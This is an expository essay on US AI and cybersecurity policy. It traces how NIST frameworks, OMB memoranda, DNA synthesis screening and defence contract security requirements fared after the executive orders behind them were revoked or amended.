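# How technical safety standards outlive the political instruments that commissioned them

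## Orders, frameworks and profiles: who issues them and what force they have

Governments often ask a technical agency to write down how organisations should manage a risk. In the United States, the request may come in an executive order, a written directive from the president to federal departments and agencies. The job often goes to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory inside the Department of Commerce. The resulting document, a commissioned standard, usually has no legal force of its own. A later president can revoke the order with a signature, but the document may remain in use because contracts and statutes refer to it and insurers, auditors and courts have come to rely on it.

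Artificial intelligence provides a recent example. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order on the safe development and use of AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to its existing risk framework. The companion was to cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). NIST released it, as the Generative AI Profile, on 26 July 2024, the day of the deadline. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the profile stayed online and organisations continued to use it. NIST last updated its catalogue entry for the profile, Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, on 8 April 2026, more than fourteen months after the revocation. The abstract in that entry still describes the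 profile as written "pursuant to" Biden's order.

### What an executive order can command

Courts treat an executive order as valid unless it violates the Constitution or an existing statute, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower explains in *Trump's executive orders can make change*. An order's authority must come from either the president's constitutional powers or a power that Congress has delegated. Scholars generally regard delegated authority as the stronger basis, according to Thrower's manuscript *Between Two Fires*. A president can direct the Secretary of Commerce to publish guidelines because the secretary reports to the president, but can compel a private company to act only under a statute.

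Executive Order 14110 commissioned guidance that did not bind companies and also set reporting requirements that did. In section 4.1, Biden directed NIST to write the generative AI companion, a similar one on secure software development, and guidelines for red-teaming, meaning structured tests that look for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. None of these obliged companies to act. For the reporting requirements in section 4.2, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for the sake of national defence. The Secretary of Commerce was to require developers of the most capable models to report on their training runs, their red-team results, and how they protected their model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output). Until the secretary set a different threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with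 more than 10^26 computing operations. Another part of the order, on foreign customers of American cloud providers, drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The entry for *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying primarily to government, which is fair for most of its length.

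The reporting duty in section 4.2 also relied on the work in section 4.1, because companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". NIST's testing guidance so stood to gain some legal force, but only through a duty in the same order, and the revocation removed the basis for that duty.

Section 4.3 set out a slower route to more durable requirements. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's AI framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making some or all of those guidelines mandatory through regulation or other action. If Homeland Security had finished exactly on time, the second period would have ended on 23 December 2024, four weeks before the revocation. A finished regulation would have outlasted the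 order, because an agency normally has to complete a new rulemaking to repeal one.

Trump's own orders on AI have the same limit. In a 2026 order on frontier models, he set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government and selected partners access to them. The order's text disclaims any mandatory licensing or permitting requirement, according to the news site The Record, though that may reflect policy as much as law. A clearer example is the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order of 29 September 2026 in which Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By the following day, NIST had renamed its topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against "SI systems". Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes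 confusion among federal agencies*, that some other agencies still wrote "AI".

Existing legal definitions did not change, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey observed in *AI by any other name?*. Biden's 2023 order and Trump's January 2025 order on AI both take their definition of "artificial intelligence" from the same section of the United States Code, which only Congress can amend.

### The revocation of January 2025

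In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), Trump revoked 67 executive orders, including Executive Order 14110 on AI, and 11 presidential memoranda. He later repeated the total of 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order takes up one line, item (ggg), between an order about COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one about sanctions in the West Bank. Trump gave no separate reasons for revoking it and needed no notice period or public comment. Because Biden had used emergency powers for part of the AI order, Trump also reported the revocation to Congress, in a letter of 17 March 2025 printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025).

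That line cancelled the instruction but did not undo what agencies had already done under it. Trump ordered two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and "take necessary steps to rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". A standard clause near the end of the order preserves any authority an agency has by statute. NIST's power to publish guidance comes from statute, so NIST kept that power throughout.

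Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the Federal Register (2025) published at the end of the month. It assigned three presidential advisers to review all actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that were, or might be, obstacles to a new policy of American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Under this procedure, a document stays in place unless someone identifies it as an obstacle and an agency acts.

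In the second order, Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, 60 days to revise two memoranda as necessary. Memorandum M-24-10 covered agencies' own use of AI, and M-24-18 covered their purchases of it. OMB memoranda turn an order's general demands into working instructions for agencies. They bind agencies, but affect private firms only indirectly, if at all, through terms in government contracts. They are about as easy to replace as orders, since OMB can issue new ones without Congress. Orders and memoranda are both political instruments, meaning directives that one administration issues and the next can revoke.

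### How long executive orders last

Most executive orders survive. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a method for estimating the time until an event occurs. She found evidence that an order's lifespan depends partly on fixed features of the order and partly on the changing political climate. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected her data and extended it to January 2021. Presidents had never revoked 74% of the nearly 6,500 orders. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued when one party held both Congress and the presidency.

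Besides revoking an order, a president can amend it, which keeps it in force with new wording, or supersede it, a looser term for suspending or displacing it. Thrower's *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013: they revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group.

These figures need careful handling because a single order, signed by Ronald Reagan in 1986, accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's original data. It revoked more than 360 other orders, all of which the White House described at the time as obsolete or inactive. In the supplement to their article, Lowande and Poznansky also show that adding or dropping control variables in the survival models can reverse the direction of the main estimates. The effect of disagreement between presidents held up best. Most orders are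 routine and administrative, as the political science site Good Authority notes in discussing past reversals, and the few that set policy keep changing. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one such policy. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

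So the 74% is a poor guide to whether a prominent order on a disputed subject will survive when the presidency changes parties. The number of revocations in January 2025 was also unusually high. By Thrower's count, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his whole first year, and Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009.

Lowande and Poznansky's explanation of why some revocations change nothing is more useful for thinking about standards. They found that presidents had revoked 21% of orders whose results are hard to undo, such as those selling land, moving property or declassifying secrets, and 30% of other orders. In one of their cases, Obama recalled surplus military equipment from local police in 2015, including tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets, and Trump revoked the order in 2017. The revocation had no practical effect on what police forces received, because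 the Defense Department had by then scrapped most of the recalled equipment. In Michigan, a National Guard facility had blown up the old armoured vehicles in target practice.

An instruction to write guidelines would probably fall into the easily revoked group under their coding rules, which exclude orders that merely ask for recommendations or prescribe procedures. The published guideline, though, is somewhat like a declassified secret, because anyone can keep a copy. But an agency can still withdraw or rewrite the official version, which is the one a contract or law may cite.

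### What NIST writes

NIST calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials, provides official time and runs laboratories in fields from engineering to information technology. It is not a regulator, because it does not license AI products, inspect the companies that make them or fine anyone for ignoring its guidance. Its documents therefore become binding only through another body's authority.

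Its main document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which it released in January 2023. A framework, in this sense, is a voluntary document that organises risk management into functions and outcomes. The mandate came from Congress, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and predates Biden's order, so the revocation left that mandate alone. NIST drafted the text after a formal request for information, three workshops and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST describes the result as voluntary and as suitable for any sector or use. The core of it consists of four functions:

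- Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and lines of accountability through which an organisation handles AI risk, at every stage.
- Map asks the organisation to establish what a particular system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect.
- Measure is the work of testing, analysing and tracking the risks that mapping has turned up.
- Manage means deciding which of those risks to deal with first, acting on them, and preparing for things to go wrong.

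Each function divides into categories and subcategories, which state outcomes and leave the method to the user. There is no pass mark.

A profile adapts a framework to one technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile covers generative AI across all sectors, and NIST has since begun another profile on critical infrastructure. On its framework page, archived in January 2025, NIST (2025) wrote that it had developed the Generative AI Profile only "in part" to fulfil the 2023 order, a slightly more qualified account than its catalogue entry suggests. The profile also serves the framework, whose statutory basis still exists.

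Control catalogues are far more specific than frameworks. NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the best known, lists individual security measures, such as limiting the number of failed login attempts. An auditor can check whether a system does that, but whether an organisation has adequately "mapped" its risks is a matter of judgement. This difference affects how easily a contract can use each kind of document. Testing guidance describes how to evaluate or red-team a system and includes little on how to run the organisation around it. NIST's page on the 2023 order (2025) listed a first public draft of a related type, on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, among the work under the order.

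NIST also builds its documents on one another without a request from any president. In October 2026, it published a draft revision of its *Information Security Handbook*, first issued in 2006, and reorganized it to follow the current version of its Cybersecurity Framework, the AI RMF's counterpart for computer security (NIST, 2026).

### From an order to someone who must comply

A president's order changes what a company does in four steps. First, the order or another political instrument directs an agency to write a document. Second, the agency publishes it. Third, somebody with power over a third party names the document in a binding text, which may be a contract clause, a statute, a regulation or a condition in an insurance policy. Fourth, a user, such as a software supplier, follows the document because the binding text requires or rewards it. Lawyers call the third step incorporation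 by reference, which means that a contract or law makes the document part of its own terms by naming it, without copying it out.

Revocation removes the first link. The agency can remove the second, and may do so if the White House presses it. Whoever wrote the binding text controls the third, and a new president has no direct power over a state legislature, an insurer or two private firms with a contract between them. Federal contracts and regulations are more exposed, though changing a clause in them still takes a separate act. Many users also follow NIST documents without any binding text requiring it, out of habit or because customers expect it, and they can stop at any time.

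"Survival" can therefore mean three different things. A document may stay published, which takes an agency almost no effort and is weak evidence that anybody reads it. People may keep using it, but evidence of that has to come from contracts, laws, audits and purchasing, not from a web page. Or its content may stay the same.

A supplier may have to follow a version that the agency has already withdrawn if its contract has a dated reference, which fixes a particular edition. With an open reference, which points to whatever edition is current, the obligation continues but its substance changes when the document is revised. This could happen with the AI RMF, which remains online and in use under a notice that NIST is revising it, partly to remove passages the White House objected to. If a state statute had an open reference to the framework, the revised text would become law without a vote in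 the legislature, unless the state's courts refused to let lawmakers delegate the choice of future wording.

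## What happened to the documents after their orders changed

NIST's power to publish comes from statute, so the agency did not need permission to keep its AI documents online after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. That does not explain why some of the order's products disappeared, or how far a statute protects a document that a president wants withdrawn.

### What NIST may publish and what it must

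NIST's general powers are in section 272 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which lists 32 activities that the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, "may" carry out. They include research on standards and test methods for computers and, since 2022, support for secure software development through frameworks and best practices. NIST may also publish technical data that matter to industry or the public. The last item covers any similar activity that the director thinks appropriate, so an official could easily find authority in the list for a guide to AI risk.

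When Congress turned the National Bureau of Standards into NIST in 1988, it kept existing standards, contracts and certifications in force "until modified or rescinded".

The president can direct the Commerce Department to withdraw a document that a statute permits but does not require. A statutory duty gives more protection, because an agency that abandoned the work altogether would be breaking the law.

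Congress gave NIST a duty of this kind for the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act was part of an annual defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021 over Trump's veto, though his objections concerned other parts of the bill. The provision, now section 278h-1 of the same title of the U.S. Code, gave NIST two years to work on the framework with outside organisations and requires periodic updates. NIST finished the framework 25 days late.

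Congress also required the framework to set out common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, robustness, fairness and bias. This limits what a White House can have removed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called on NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST can define fairness differently in response, but a framework with no definition of fairness would not meet the statute's requirements.

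*Unleashing AI*, by two lawyers at McCarter & English, points out that another law directs NIST to support research and standards on detecting synthetic media, which may conflict with deleting references to misinformation from the AI RMF. That conflict looks weaker, since NIST could do the research without using the word "misinformation" in the framework.

NIST's duty to maintain the framework has no end date, but the same section authorises funding for its AI work only through fiscal year 2025. The authorised amount rose from $64 million in 2021 to $93.7 million in 2025. Congress can still appropriate money without an authorisation, and NIST needs some for the staff to revise the framework properly.

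The Generative AI Profile has less legal protection. The 2025 printing of section 278h-1 does not mention any profile. NIST was able to write this one under its general AI mission, and Trump could have had it withdrawn without changing NIST's duty to maintain a framework. He seems not to have done so. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which surveys the field in mid-2026, treats the profile as current guidance. The profile identifies twelve areas of risk that are specific to generative AI or made worse by it, and suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to one of the AI RMF's four functions.

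Dhiman also describes the AI RMF as widely adopted despite the revocation, and a little direct testimony supports this. In June 2025, more than four months after the order was revoked, Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House committee that NIST's AI standards were "actually pretty good" and that his company followed many of the recommendations, News From The States reported. Shah was speaking about the framework, not the profile, and one executive's remark cannot show how common the practice is.

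### How the Cybersecurity Framework moved into statute

The best-known case of a commissioned standard outgrowing its order is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Several bills to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, failed in Congress in 2011 and 2012, and President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13636 instead on 12 February 2013. He directed NIST to lead in developing a voluntary framework and gave regulators no new powers.

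None of the major bills in that Congress or the previous one had proposed that NIST coordinate such an effort with the private sector in the lead, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hundreds of organisations took part, and NIST released the first version in February 2014. Some critics thought the order offered little beyond existing processes, and others worried it would make legislation less likely.

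Legislation on NIST's role, at least, followed within the year. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which became law on 18 December 2014, gave NIST a new task in section 272, to support, "on an ongoing basis", voluntary and industry-led standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. Some of the wording came straight from Obama's order, which had asked for an approach that was "prioritized, flexible, repeatable, performance-based, and cost-effective". The U.S. Code now has the same five adjectives in the same sequence.

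Congress also added protections for industry. NIST may not use this work to require particular products or solutions, and federal, state and local agencies may not regulate companies using information the companies give NIST for this work. Later amendments required NIST to consider small businesses (2018) and universities (2022).

This part of the statute doesn't name the Cybersecurity Framework or fix its text. Congress made the task permanent and left the wording to NIST, which has since issued two new versions, in 2018 and 2024. Congress went further in a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, on NIST's security standards for federal computer systems, which makes an open reference to a workforce framework by citing its publication number followed by the words "or successor framework".

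Trump gave the Cybersecurity Framework a further basis in May 2017, when his Executive Order 13800 required the head of every federal agency to use the framework, or any successor to it, to manage the agency's cyber risk. The security company UpGuard notes that the order also made agency heads accountable for their agencies' risk management. Obama had commissioned the framework as voluntary guidance for infrastructure operators, but it became compulsory for federal agencies under a president from the other party.

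Executive Order 13636, however, appears never to have been revoked, so it cannot show whether a standard survives the revocation of its order. The Office of the Federal Register's *2013 Barack Obama Executive Orders*, the official record of changes to Obama's orders, showed no revocation or amendment in a copy from about 2015. In April 2024 Biden replaced a directive that Obama had issued alongside the order, but left the order in place. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, hosted by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, refers to a list of infrastructure that Homeland Security must still draw up under section 9 of the order. Trump did not include the order in his mass revocation of January 2025. In June 2025 he amended two other cybersecurity orders, 13694 and 14144, through the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts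 to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*.

The original order, the statute and the 2017 order have all supported the framework at the same time. No president has revoked the original order, so this precedent does not show whether the other two would be enough to sustain the framework without it. The history does show one way a framework can get into statute. NIST published quickly, a large part of industry contributed to the text, and Congress adopted the order's terms while the president who had signed it was still in office.

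The AI RMF is also a poor test of whether a standard can outlive the order that commissioned it, because its mandate never depended on Biden's order. Documents that would not have existed in the same form without that order are a better test. One is the Generative AI Profile, which came from the order and is not supported by a statute like the one Congress passed for cybersecurity in 2014.

### Eight products of Executive Order 14110

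The table below lists what happened to eight of these documents. For some, the latest information is from 2025, so a few entries could have changed by late 2026.

| Product | Issuer and force | State on 20 January 2025 | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | NIST; voluntary | Final since 26 July 2024 | Online; NIST updated its catalogue entry in April 2026 |
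| Secure-development profile for AI models (SP 800-218A) | NIST; voluntary | Final since 26 July 2024 | No withdrawal known |
| Guidance on managing misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1) | NIST; voluntary | Second public draft, open for comment | No final version known |
| Memorandum M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | OMB; binding on agencies | In force | Replaced by M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 |
| Memorandum M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI | OMB; binding on agencies | Partly in force | Replaced by M-25-22 on 3 April 2025 |
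| Compute reporting rule | Commerce Department; would have bound companies | Proposed in September 2024 | No final rule known |
| Nucleic acid synthesis screening framework | White House science office; condition of federal research funding | Published; purchasing condition not yet in effect | Trump ordered a revision or replacement in May 2025; the August 2025 deadline passed without one |
| Report on a red-teaming exercise | NIST; no force | Finished but unpublished | Still unpublished in August 2025 |

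NIST finalized the two surviving profiles on the same day, almost six months before the revocation. In January 2025 it listed final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards among its work under the order. The misuse guidance, which covers dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, was still a draft. NIST published a second draft in mid-January and invited comments until mid-March, so the presidency changed hands during the comment period. Anybody can still read the draft, but a contract or statute that cited it would be citing a document that NIST had not finished.

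The Commerce Department's proposed compute reporting rule would have required developers to report every quarter on training runs above the order's threshold, and owners of very large computing clusters to report too. The rule was not finalized before the administration changed, so it never became binding. Even if it had been, the new administration would have had a strong argument for repealing it, because the president's direction to collect the information was no longer in force.

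NIST never published its report on a two-day red-teaming exercise that it helped run at a computer security conference in Virginia in October 2024. Participants attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, Will Knight reported in WIRED in August 2025. NIST finished the report near the end of Biden's term. Knight's sources said it was one of several AI documents that NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. If they are right, the election affected what NIST published before Trump had revoked anything.

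The report is only loosely linked to the order, since Biden had asked for red-teaming guidelines and not for this exercise. It matters here because the participants assessed the systems with the Generative AI Profile and, according to Knight, found some of its risk categories too poorly defined to be useful in practice. The profile stayed in circulation, but NIST withheld some of the best evidence about how to improve it.

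### The nucleic acid synthesis screening framework

Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, and someone with bad intentions could buy pieces of a dangerous pathogen. Biden's executive order addressed this risk because AI tools might help such a person design one. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a framework for screening these purchases, and OSTP published one on 29 April 2024.

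Suppliers who follow the framework compare each order with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code that help make a pathogen or toxin harmful. They also check that the customer is legitimate, report suspicious orders and keep records. OSTP initially set the screening length at 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. It planned to shorten this to 50 in October 2026 so that buyers could not evade the check by ordering a sequence in small pieces.

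OSTP has no power to regulate these suppliers, so it relied on their customers. From 26 April 2025, agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. By then Trump had revoked the order that called for the framework, but nobody had withdrawn the framework itself.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after that start date, Trump signed a separate order on the safety of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework and called for comprehensive, verifiable screening, with enforcement terms for researchers who broke the rules. As written, this was stricter than Biden's version. But OSTP missed the early August deadline, which left funders and suppliers with a framework the president had ordered changed and no replacement.

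The promise in May of something better did more damage than the revocation in January, because it gave suppliers good reason to delay spending on screening for 50-nucleotide fragments and universities good reason to delay their purchasing policies. Both presidents supported screening, so disagreement over whether to screen explains little of the delay.

### The OMB memoranda, practice by practice

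On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline Trump had set, OMB replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22. AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024) now marks M-24-18 as defunct, but much of both memoranda's content carried over.

In M-24-10, OMB required agencies to follow minimum practices before and while using AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Nine practices applied to both kinds of system, and six more applied to those affecting rights. M-25-21 has a single category, "high-impact" AI, and seven practices.

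| Minimum practice in M-24-10 (March 2024) | Counterpart in M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|
| Complete an AI impact assessment | Kept |
| Test the system in a real-world context | Kept, as pre-deployment testing |
| Have the system independently evaluated | Kept, as an independent review within the impact assessment |
| Monitor the system while in use | Kept |
| Re-evaluate its risks regularly | Merged into monitoring and reassessment |
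| Mitigate new risks as they emerge | Merged into monitoring |
| Train the people who operate it | Kept |
| Provide human oversight of significant decisions | Kept |
| Give the public notice in plain language | No separate practice; agencies still publish an inventory of AI uses |
| Assess effects on equity and mitigate discrimination | No separate practice; the impact assessment covers civil rights |
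| Monitor for discrimination during use | No separate practice |
| Consult affected communities and the public | Kept, as feedback from end users and the public |
| Notify people whom a decision harms | No separate practice |
| Provide human review and a remedy | Kept, as remedies or appeals |
| Let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions | No separate practice |

By this count, ten of the fifteen practices carried over in some form. The five that were dropped concern discrimination or what agencies must tell and offer the people affected. Engineering and management practices, including testing, monitoring and staff training, carried over almost intact.

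The definition of covered systems also changed little. McCarter & English summarise high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". OMB had used nearly the same wording for rights-impacting AI in 2024. Chief AI officers and internal governance boards remained, though OMB now told the officers to speed up adoption as well as manage risk.

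The purchasing memoranda show a similar overlap. Young (2024) organised M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, around collaboration within an agency, managing risk and performance, and a competitive market in which agencies avoid dependence on one vendor. McCarter & English's summary of M-25-22 includes close counterparts to all three. OMB added a preference for American AI products, to the maximum extent possible.

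OMB replaced M-24-18 instead of repealing it partly because OMB had statutory duties of its own. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, had cited both Biden's order and the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 statute. Under that act, OMB must provide a means of ensuring that agencies' AI contracts follow its guidance. Withdrawing M-24-18 without a replacement would have left that duty unmet. Trump had also asked for revision rather than abolition.

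Young also included a footnote stating that the memorandum's requirements are independent of one another, so that if a court blocked one, the rest would remain in effect. This was sensible protection against a lawsuit, but the next director of OMB could still replace the whole memorandum.

Comparing the wording also makes the continuity look smoother than it was. M-24-10 required agencies to have the minimum practices in place by 1 December 2024, subject to extensions and waivers. M-25-21 gave them until April 2026, a year after it was issued, so an agency that had fallen behind gained 16 months. M-24-18 had barely taken effect. Apart from contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, it covered solicitations issued from 23 March 2025 and renewals after that date. OMB published its replacement eleven days later, which left suppliers little time to adapt to it.

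### Why some products survived

Finished documents seem to have fared much better than unfinished ones. The clearest comparison available is within NIST, because the documents share the same agency, legal authority and lack of binding force. Two profiles that NIST had completed by July 2024 stayed available. The misuse guidance, still a draft in January 2025, stalled, and so did the red-teaming report. Somebody has to decide to withdraw a published document, and perhaps defend that decision, whereas an unfinished one can fail because nobody makes a decision about it.

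NIST might have dropped the misuse guidance even if it had been further along, because it dealt with catastrophic risks from powerful models, a more contested subject in early 2025 than secure software development. The Generative AI Profile is evidence against this, since it stayed up even though it covers harmful bias and false information, subjects the new administration disliked at least as much. With so few documents to compare, though, subject matter could still explain part of the difference.

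The contrast between voluntary and coercive products is harder to interpret. The compute reporting rule would have imposed the heaviest duties on companies, and it failed, but it was unfinished, so its failure doesn't show that coercion was the cause. A final rule would probably have attracted more opposition than a voluntary profile and been harder to remove. These effects work against each other, and Executive Order 14110 produced no finished regulation on frontier models that would show which is stronger.

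The effect of who issued a document is also difficult to separate from the effect of its practical force. OMB writes memoranda to carry out the president's policy, so a new president has good reason to replace them. NIST writes for a much wider audience, and a new administration gains less by removing a technical guide that binds nobody. But in this group, the political offices issued the documents with practical force over agencies and grant recipients, while NIST issued the voluntary ones. Either difference could explain the lower survival rate of OMB's and OSTP's texts.

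The NIST profiles and the OMB memoranda lasted in opposite ways. The Generative AI Profile kept its title and text but lost the policy that had called for it, and agencies didn't have to follow it merely because it was still online. Most of the practices in M-24-10 continued to bind agencies under a new name, even though the memorandum itself lost its number and standing. Judging the documents only by whether the originals were still available would therefore overstate the Profile's success and miss that federal agencies still had to follow most of M-24-10's practices.

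Trump's own order on frontier models, reported in June in *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026), uses the same method as Biden's. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes what appears to be the same order as giving agencies until 1 August 2026 to design a voluntary framework. If this framework is the arrangement for early access to frontier models, it will be more fragile than a NIST profile. Companies can keep reading a profile after the government loses interest in it, but early access requires the government to keep taking part.

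## Defence contracts and the NIST 800-171 security requirements

NIST's Generative AI Profile survived the revocation of the order that commissioned it, but only as voluntary guidance. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements, has legal force because the Department of Defense writes it into contracts. In July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, suspended its plan to have outside assessors check that companies met the requirements, but the requirements stayed in force.

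### From an executive order to a contract clause

President Obama signed Executive Order 13556 on 4 November 2010. Until then, agencies had marked sensitive but unclassified papers with their own labels, each with its own handling rules. Obama replaced the labels with a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI), and put the National Archives in charge of it. CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Technical drawings of military equipment are a typical example.

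The order dealt with how agencies handle information, but much CUI is stored on computers owned by companies and universities. NIST wrote SP 800-171 for those computers and published the first version in 2015. Revision 2, from 2020, has 110 requirements. For example, a company must encrypt CUI on laptops and phones and keep a written security plan. NIST took most of the requirements from its control catalogue, SP 800-53, and left out those that only a government agency would need. The requirements in SP 800-171, like the controls in the catalogue, are specific enough for an assessor to check.

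The department made the list binding through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), a purchasing rulebook with standard clauses for buyers to put in their contracts. *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) makes SP 800-171 the minimum for any company system that holds the department's sensitive information, and set a deadline of 31 December 2017 for putting the requirements in place. Contractors must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The final rule, published in October 2016 (Federal Register, 2016), exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products.

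The clause allows a contractor to ask the department's chief information officer to accept a different measure that works equally well, or to agree that a requirement does not apply to its situation.

The department adopted the clause under its purchasing powers, so revoking Executive Order 13556 would not remove the clause. No president appears to have revoked the order, so this is untested. Revocation could still make the clause harder to apply, because the clause defines protected information partly by the National Archives' registry of CUI categories. If the Archives stopped maintaining the registry, companies would still have to meet 110 requirements but might be less sure which files the requirements covered.

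### How the duty reaches subcontractors

A main contractor rarely does all the work itself, and it passes drawings to its subcontractors along with the work. Paragraph (m) of the clause therefore requires it to put the same clause into certain subcontracts, a duty known as a flow-down. The duty covers subcontracts that involve the protected information and those for support that the military regards as critical to operations. The main contractor must include the clause "without alteration, except to identify the parties". Because the copied clause includes paragraph (m), each subcontractor has the same duty towards its own suppliers.

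An aircraft manufacturer might hire a company to build landing gear, and that company might hire a small machine shop to cut one part from a controlled drawing. The machine shop has no contract with the Pentagon, but it must still meet the 110 requirements because its customer's contract obliges the customer to pass them on.

Flow-down also makes a requirement harder to remove. The Pentagon can amend its contract with the aircraft manufacturer, but it is not a party to the two subcontracts below. The manufacturer has to change the first, and the landing-gear company has to change the second. Either might prefer to keep the requirement, since it could lose future work after a leak from a supplier. When the department suspended outside certification in 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight advised main contractors to review whether their certification terms for subcontractors were still enforceable,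 necessary or appropriate (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*).

### Scores, affirmations and certification

At first the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that companies were not consistently protecting CUI as their contracts required, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. In the annual defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress then required the department to develop a consistent and comprehensive framework for improving its suppliers' cybersecurity.

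One of the department's two responses was to require contractors, under an interim rule that took effect on 30 November 2020, to score themselves against SP 800-171 and enter the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much the gap matters. The deductions can add up to more than 110, so scores can be as low as −203.

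The second response was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which a company must show that it meets a specified level before it can win a contract. CMMC checks whether contractors meet the security requirements they already have, and adds almost none of its own.

| CMMC level | Information covered | Security requirements | Check as designed | During the 2026 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
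| 1 | Routine, non-public contract information | 15 basic requirements | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | Outside assessor every three years for defence-related CUI; self-assessment for the rest | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The 110, plus 24 from a related NIST document | Government assessors every three years | Buyers may not ask for this level |

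At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. This affirmation is a self-attestation, like the software-security form that the White House budget office no longer requires.

CMMC took a long time to reach contracts. Companies objected to the complexity and cost of the first version, and in November 2021 the department announced a simpler one, with assessments estimated to cost between $4,042 and $117,768. It completed the rule establishing the programme in October 2024. A second rule, published in September 2025, put CMMC into contracts from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The first Trump administration started the programme, the Biden administration redesigned it, and the second Trump administration put it into effect. *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (Federal News Network, 2025) reported that the programme had got through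 the new administration's early drive against regulation.

### Which revision a contract means

The defence clause combines features of a dated and an open reference. The government invites bids by issuing a solicitation. Contractors' systems must meet the version of SP 800-171 "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", unless the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, authorises another.

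For the department, this works as an open reference. A new NIST revision applies to the next solicitation without any amendment to the clause. For a company that has already won a contract, the reference is dated, because it points to the version in effect when the solicitation was issued. A company with an old contract and a new one could therefore have to meet two versions of SP 800-171 on the same network. The department, however, interpreted the clause as requiring the most current revision, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Miss Me with Rev. 3* (2024).

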